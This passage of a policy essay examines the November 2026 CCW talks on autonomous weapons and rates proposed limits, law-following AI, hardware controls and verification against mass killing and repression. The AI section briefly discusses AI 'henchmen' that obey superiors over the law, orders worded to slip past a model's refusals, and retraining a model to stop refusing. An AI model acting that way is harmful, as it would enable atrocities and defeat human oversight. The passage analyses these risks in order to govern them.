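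Many supporters had also lost patience with discussion. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days a year if it received another mandate like the last one. The ICRC's delegate said that the experts' old mandate was finished. Norway thought that governments could settle the remaining questions during negotiations, with help from specialists where necessary. That seems reasonable, because governments have little reason to make concessions before negotiations begin. But it would not help with governments that don't want binding rules.

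### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the one in Geneva was scheduled for 16 to 20 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a one-year negotiating mandate, and Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots joined that call.

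Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to Africanews, campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. Despite its wartime need for weapons, Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to a Ukrainian summary of *The Guardian*'s report.

The talks continued overnight and ended early on Saturday 21 November. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the word "elaborate". The two words probably mean the same thing here, since Yeni Şafak's report relies on a French-language broadcaster and the French *élaborer*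 can be translated as either.

The experts now have two years to write the instrument and recommend its legal form. Their previous task covered only elements of an instrument. They may recommend a binding protocol, a possibility Nakamitsu called "still open", according to Anews. Campaigners had wanted a one-year schedule, while the United States had proposed five years.

Despite this concession, the governments that rejected binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028, because the CCW still works by consensus. They could also accept a protocol that merely restates existing law. Thöni said the talks would clarify which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, but governments have disagreed about this for years.

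Thöni and Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said the outcome amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well governments follow the CCW's existing rules, at a time when wars are killing more civilians.

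### What the majority could do without consensus

Panama suggested using Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate by September would be enough. But the conference would probably also need consensus to adopt anything, so it might deadlock too.

The majority could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as like-minded governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might do this if the CCW failed. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned against a separate treaty because competing forums could deepen the divisions. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most capable of building the weapons stayed out.

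This is a serious weakness of a separate treaty, but a CCW protocol would have it too, because a protocol binds only the countries that join. Russia or the United States could therefore allow a protocol and not join it. One reason for them to block it anyway is that a treaty can influence countries outside it. It might make allies reluctant to host the weapons, banks to finance them and customers to buy them, which is close to the stigma that India says it wants to avoid.

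## Which proposed limits would prevent mass killing or mass repression

A treaty that restrains an invading army may do nothing to protect people from surveillance by their own government, so the table has separate ratings for each of eight proposals against three attackers. The ratings are rough judgements of how much each limit would help if governments adopted it.

| Proposal | A state attacks another people | A government turns on its own | An armed group attacks a city |
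|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Helps against fast attacks, not slow ones | Little, unless it applies in peacetime | Some, by shrinking the supply |
| Limits on number, area and duration | Little without a cap on the total | Little | Little |
| Large swarms treated as weapons of mass destruction | Some, if others would intervene | Little | Helps most here |
| Minimum number of people in command | Some | Strong, if the ruler can't choose them | None |
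| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Some, if it follows the law of war | Strong against a coup, weak once the ruler changes the law | Little |
| Courts and legislatures | Weak in a popular war | Strong in a democracy, almost none in an autocracy | Little |
| Export controls on chips | Some delay to advanced AI, little effect on drones | Little effect on existing surveillance | Little |
| International taboo on AI-enabled repression | Little | Some, slowly | Little |

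### Bans and limits on the weapons

Aguirre argues in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020) that a ban should start with weapons such as the drones in *Slaughterbots*, which are easy to abuse and offer major powers relatively little military advantage. Infantry have since become one of the most common targets for drones in Ukraine, so armies would now give up more by accepting such a ban.

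Such a ban would do most to prevent a fast attack, because the attacker would then need tens of thousands of pilots, many of whom could refuse. A few hundred pilots could still carry out a slower campaign with drones that the ban doesn't cover.

The ban would also not cover software that proposes targets. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of American and Israeli attacks in February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. According to a *Military Times* investigation, the likely cause was old data in the Pentagon's AI targeting system, which still listed the school as a military compound. People had accepted the target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied.

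The ICRC supports limits on how many autonomous weapons can be used at a time, over what area and for how long. These limits help a commander foresee what one release of weapons will do, but they don't restrict how many releases an army makes. If a treaty allowed 50 weapons at a time over one square kilometre, an army could cover a city of 100 square kilometres with 100 releases and repeat this the next day. Only a cap on each country's total number of these weapons would limit the deaths, and it would have to count every piloted drone that new software could make autonomous.

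Treating large swarms as weapons of mass destruction would bring in the agencies and export rules that governments already use against nuclear and chemical weapons. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn also wants governments to debate when a swarm attack would justify military intervention. He thinks a 10,000-drone attack on civilians might justify it, but a two-drone attack on a base during a war probably should not. The threat of intervention could deter a weak state but is unlikely to deter a nuclear power.

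Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would work best for keeping them from armed groups, since even governments that reject limits on their own arsenals don't want rebels to have such weapons. Viveros Álvarez, in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, points to a 2004 UN Security Council resolution on stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the Council would have to extend it to drone swarms. The classification would rarely matter for repression, because police could frighten a crowd with 50 drones, too few to count as a weapon of mass destruction.

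### The gap between the law of war and peacetime repression

A text limited to international humanitarian law does not cover a ruler's repression of people in peacetime. This is a particular problem for any new CCW protocol, because a 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars but expressly left out riots and other internal disturbances.

Governments writing a protocol could choose a wider scope. Members of the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines promise never to use these weapons "under any circumstances", which includes peacetime. But the chemical weapons treaty lets police use tear gas to control riots, and governments might want a similar exception for drones that injure rather than kill.

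Human rights law applies in peacetime. It protects life, privacy and peaceful assembly, so it covers mass surveillance as well as shootings. But China signed the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1998 and has never ratified it. Countries that have ratified it may suspend some rights in an emergency, though not the right to life. The UN committee that hears complaints can't enforce its findings, so people whose rights are violated often can't get the law applied.

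Viveros Álvarez looks to criminal law instead. War crimes require a war, but a court can convict someone of crimes against humanity in peacetime if the acts were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. She argues that any use of a weapon of mass destruction would meet this test. That goes too far, since an army could use a large swarm against enemy troops alone. A massacre of civilians would meet the test whatever weapon the killers used.

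Amodei wants crimes against humanity to include some large-scale surveillance and propaganda with powerful AI, and certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons. The International Criminal Court's current list of these crimes includes imprisonment and persecution, which could apply to China's actions in Xinjiang, but not surveillance by itself. The United States, China, Russia and Israel have not joined the court, and it can't normally try their officials for what they do at home.

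### People who have to agree

A law could require a minimum number of people in a drone army's chain of command, to prevent a handful of people from controlling it. But if the law only caps the number of drones per operator, an operator who refuses an order stops only their own drones, so when 5% of operators refuse, the ruler still has 95% of the force.

If every member of a group has to approve a drone attack, one refusal stops it. Ten members who each had an independent 5% chance of refusing would block an attack 40% of the time, and 100 such members would block it more than 99% of the time. But if the ruler picked 100 loyalists who each had a 0.1% chance of refusing, the group would block it less than 10% of the time. A small group that included judges and opposition politicians would probably protect people better than a large one chosen by the ruler.

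Armies would object that such approvals are too slow for war. A country could require them only when weapons are used at home, where a coup would take place.

The rule would protect foreigners less, because everyone in the group might share the government's hostility towards them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might still insist that its adversaries keep human control, since a fully autonomous force without compassion would be more dangerous than one run by enemy officers.

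### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI systems take over the work of officials and soldiers, their makers could train them to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law should require this of AI agents, meaning systems that do computer-based work as competently as human experts. They call agents that are loyal to their superiors but not to the law "AI henchmen". AI agents lack the fear of prison or lawsuits that can deter human officials from breaking the law.

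O'Keefe and colleagues would bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless the agents demonstrably follow the law. To show why, they give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny an inmate medicine, which permanently damages the inmate's eyesight. An American inmate can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. An AI warden is not a "person" under the relevant statute, and some states are immune from such claims, so the inmate might get nothing.

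The proposal is strongest against a sudden coup, because an order to surround parliament is plainly illegal. It is weaker against a ruler who changes the law. Xinjiang's government amended its regulations in October 2018 to authorise the camps, well over a year after officials began detaining people in them. An AI guard that followed the amended regulations would have continued to hold the detainees.

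Some AI-enabled repression may be legal under existing laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. For example, Amodei writes that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could then work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

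Refusals could also fail all at once. Soldiers each decide for themselves whether to obey, but copies of a model share its weaknesses, so an order worded to get past one copy may get past them all. Aguirre argues that a weapon that can disobey its commander may become uncontrollable, while one that can't disobey removes an existing barrier to atrocities.

The AI would have to follow the law of war when dealing with foreigners, because a country's constitution gives them little protection abroad. But an armed group could download a freely available model and train it to stop refusing.

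### Limits built into the hardware

A ruler might retrain the software to remove its limits, so some researchers would build the limits into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that could make a drone follow fixed rules or obey a proper chain of command, including democratic control of the military. Devices that enforce the rules would offer more protection than devices that only report on compliance, because the owner can stop the reports and break the rules at any moment.

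*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes building legal limits into dedicated hardware inside the weapon, which would enforce them even without communications. But a drone that is out of contact can't receive a new order to stop, so only the limits already on board would restrain it.

Expiring licences could avoid this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a chip that slows down or stops unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. If parliament had to renew the licences of an army's drones every week, it could disarm a coup within days by letting them lapse.

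But a ruler who seizes power also has the drones and engineers who can modify them. The same paper cites researchers who call remote enforcement "highly speculative". It finds that today's chip security falls well short of what could resist a state with physical access to the chips, though the gap is narrowing.

### Courts, legislatures and AI companies

Amodei would let branches of government other than the executive oversee AI weapons directly. He also supports new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment. Legislatures and courts can do the most before a weapons build-up is complete, when a legislature can still refuse to fund it. A court that rules after a coup may find nobody willing to enforce its judgment. In an autocracy, neither the legislature nor the courts are independent, and in a popular war abroad, a legislature may support the attack.

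He also proposes that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda, or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. These promises are meant to prevent a coup from inside an AI company. Outsiders would need access to the company's computers to know whether it was keeping its promises.

### Chips and an international taboo

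Amodei thinks that refusing to sell China chips, chip-making tools and data centres may be the most important measure. He says China is several years behind in mass-producing the best chips, and he expects powerful AI to arrive in that time. Export controls could therefore delay the AI strategic adviser and AI master hacker he fears, because both need enormous data centres.

Export controls on data-centre chips would barely affect the surveillance that is already possible. Reading all the messages in the earlier Xinjiang example means processing about 90,000 words a second. If one data-centre chip can read 10,000 words a second with a small language model, the job takes nine chips. Even if the chips were ten times slower, smugglers could supply the 90 needed. The controls also don't cover the small computers in Russia's self-targeting drones. Separate sanctions forbid selling those computers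 to Russia, but resellers still supply them. Export controls also don't protect the citizens of the country that makes the chips.

Amodei also proposes that democracies set strict limits at home and then use that precedent to build an international taboo against the worst abuses. A taboo can influence officials who want trade, foreign travel or respectability, but it will have less effect on a ruler who thinks that losing power means prison. Amodei also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", so Chinese leaders may well see the taboo as another attempt to weaken them.

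### What inspectors could check

Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Only one was illegal, and the inspectors identified it by the neutrons its warheads emitted.

Inspectors cannot tell whether a drone is autonomous by measuring it. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains that the same drone can attack with or without an operator, depending on its control software. Even if an army let inspectors read the code, it could upload another version after they left. ICRAC (2018), a group of academics who want limits on military robots, called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option.

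Inspectors could still check other things, though a determined government could get around each of them.

| What they check | What it could show | How a government could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | How many armed drones it has, and of what types | Hide small drones, or convert declared ones later |
| Production | Whether output suits ordinary defence or far exceeds it | Build drones in civilian factories |
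| Exercises | How many drones each operator controls | Leave the autonomous mode switched off |
| Records of attacks | Whether a person approved each one | Leave out attacks, or approve everything unread |
| Component sales | Unusually large purchases of onboard computers | Buy through resellers |

Altmann describes a way to check records of attacks. The control station would record what the operator saw and did, and the weapon would record when it fired. Software would turn each recording into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the recording but doesn't reveal what is in it. The station would send its code to the weapon straight after the attack, as evidence that a link existed. Inspectors would collect the codes. Months later, when the recordings no longer had military value, inspectors could request some and check that they still produced the same codes.

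Random checks could be quite effective at finding attacks that no person approved. If 1% of an army's recorded attacks lacked human approval, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If the share were one in 10,000, the chance would be only 3%.

An army that keeps its own records could leave out an illegal attack. A recording of an operator pressing a button doesn't show that the operator considered the target. Drones that explode on impact would have to send their data back before then, and jamming could prevent that.

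Wreckage could expose some of the missing attacks. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that a drone without a specialised AI chip probably can't choose targets, while one that can't receive commands may well have chosen its own. Speed and numbers are also clues, since hundreds of drones that adapt to events together are unlikely to each have an operator. But an army can encrypt a drone's memory or make the drone destroy itself.

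*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical tools that don't yet exist. Such inspections could support limits on advanced AI, but a drone doesn't need a data centre to recognise a person, and a government that uses its data centres to watch its own people is unlikely to let foreign inspectors in.

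Many governments have accepted arms control treaties with no oversight. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had none. Countries made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s.

### What earlier bans suggest

| Weapon and year of treaty | Military value | Ease of detection | Great-power support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
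| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Hard before use, because armies have many other lasers | The United States, Russia and China joined | No known widespread use |
| Landmines, 1997 | Considerable, especially on long borders | Fairly easy after use, because mines stay in the ground | None of the three joined | Most countries gave them up, but Russia still uses them |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Low against protected troops, high against civilians | Fairly easy, because factories and stocks are visible and attacks leave traces | All three joined | Members destroyed their declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used the weapons |
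| Autonomous drones that target people, no treaty | High | Hard | The United States and Russia oppose binding rules | |

The ban on blinding lasers shows that great powers can give up a weapon before their armies depend on it, even with little verification, but it isn't evidence that they would give up weapons they value as much as drones.

The ban on landmines shows that a treaty can change what most armies do even if the great powers don't join. But recent European withdrawals suggest that such a treaty may not keep a country that fears invasion from leaving. Wan and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from cluster munitions. Supporters of a ban left the CCW process in 2007, set a two-year deadline and allowed decisions by vote, and 111 countries signed the resulting treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since, though Wan and colleagues say that using them now does real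 damage to a country's reputation.

The ban on **chemical weapons** is the most relevant precedent for preventing mass killing, and its record on destroying stockpiles is the most encouraging. But deleted targeting software is easier to restore than destroyed nerve gas, which takes a factory to replace. The ban also failed in Syria, the case that matters most for repression. Syria joined in 2013, and UN-backed investigators found that its government used sarin on its own people again in 2017.

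Aguirre prefers a comparison with biological weapons, which most countries banned by treaty in 1972. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) also cites that treaty as evidence that fear of extreme risks can produce global rules. The treaty did create a strong norm, but it has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining.

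### Would only the scrupulous comply?

The Soviet case supports the main objection to a treaty, that some governments would cheat while honest ones disarmed. Aguirre replies that no serious campaigner wants one side to give up these weapons alone, since a treaty would bind all its members. This addresses the worry about unilateral disarmament, but members could still cheat in secret.

Piloted drones are easy to make autonomous. If one army converted its drones secretly, an honest opponent with similar drones and some defensive research could probably follow within weeks. Cheating would therefore bring only a temporary advantage, though perhaps a serious one in a surprise attack. The ease of conversion also makes the treaty fragile, because everybody could abandon it quickly.

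A treaty could also reduce proliferation even if some governments cheat. An armed group that wants 200,000 self-targeting drones needs an industrial supplier. If manufacturers can't legally sell such drones, fewer will make them for export, and banks and customs officers will have a reason to stop the sales. Targeting software would still spread, since anyone can copy it.

None of this helps much against a government that attacks its own people. The people can't convert drones of their own and retaliate, so a ruler who plans repression risks little by signing a treaty and ignoring it. Stigma may persuade other countries to stop lending to that ruler or selling the necessary equipment, but such pressure usually works slowly and is less effective against an economy as large as China's.
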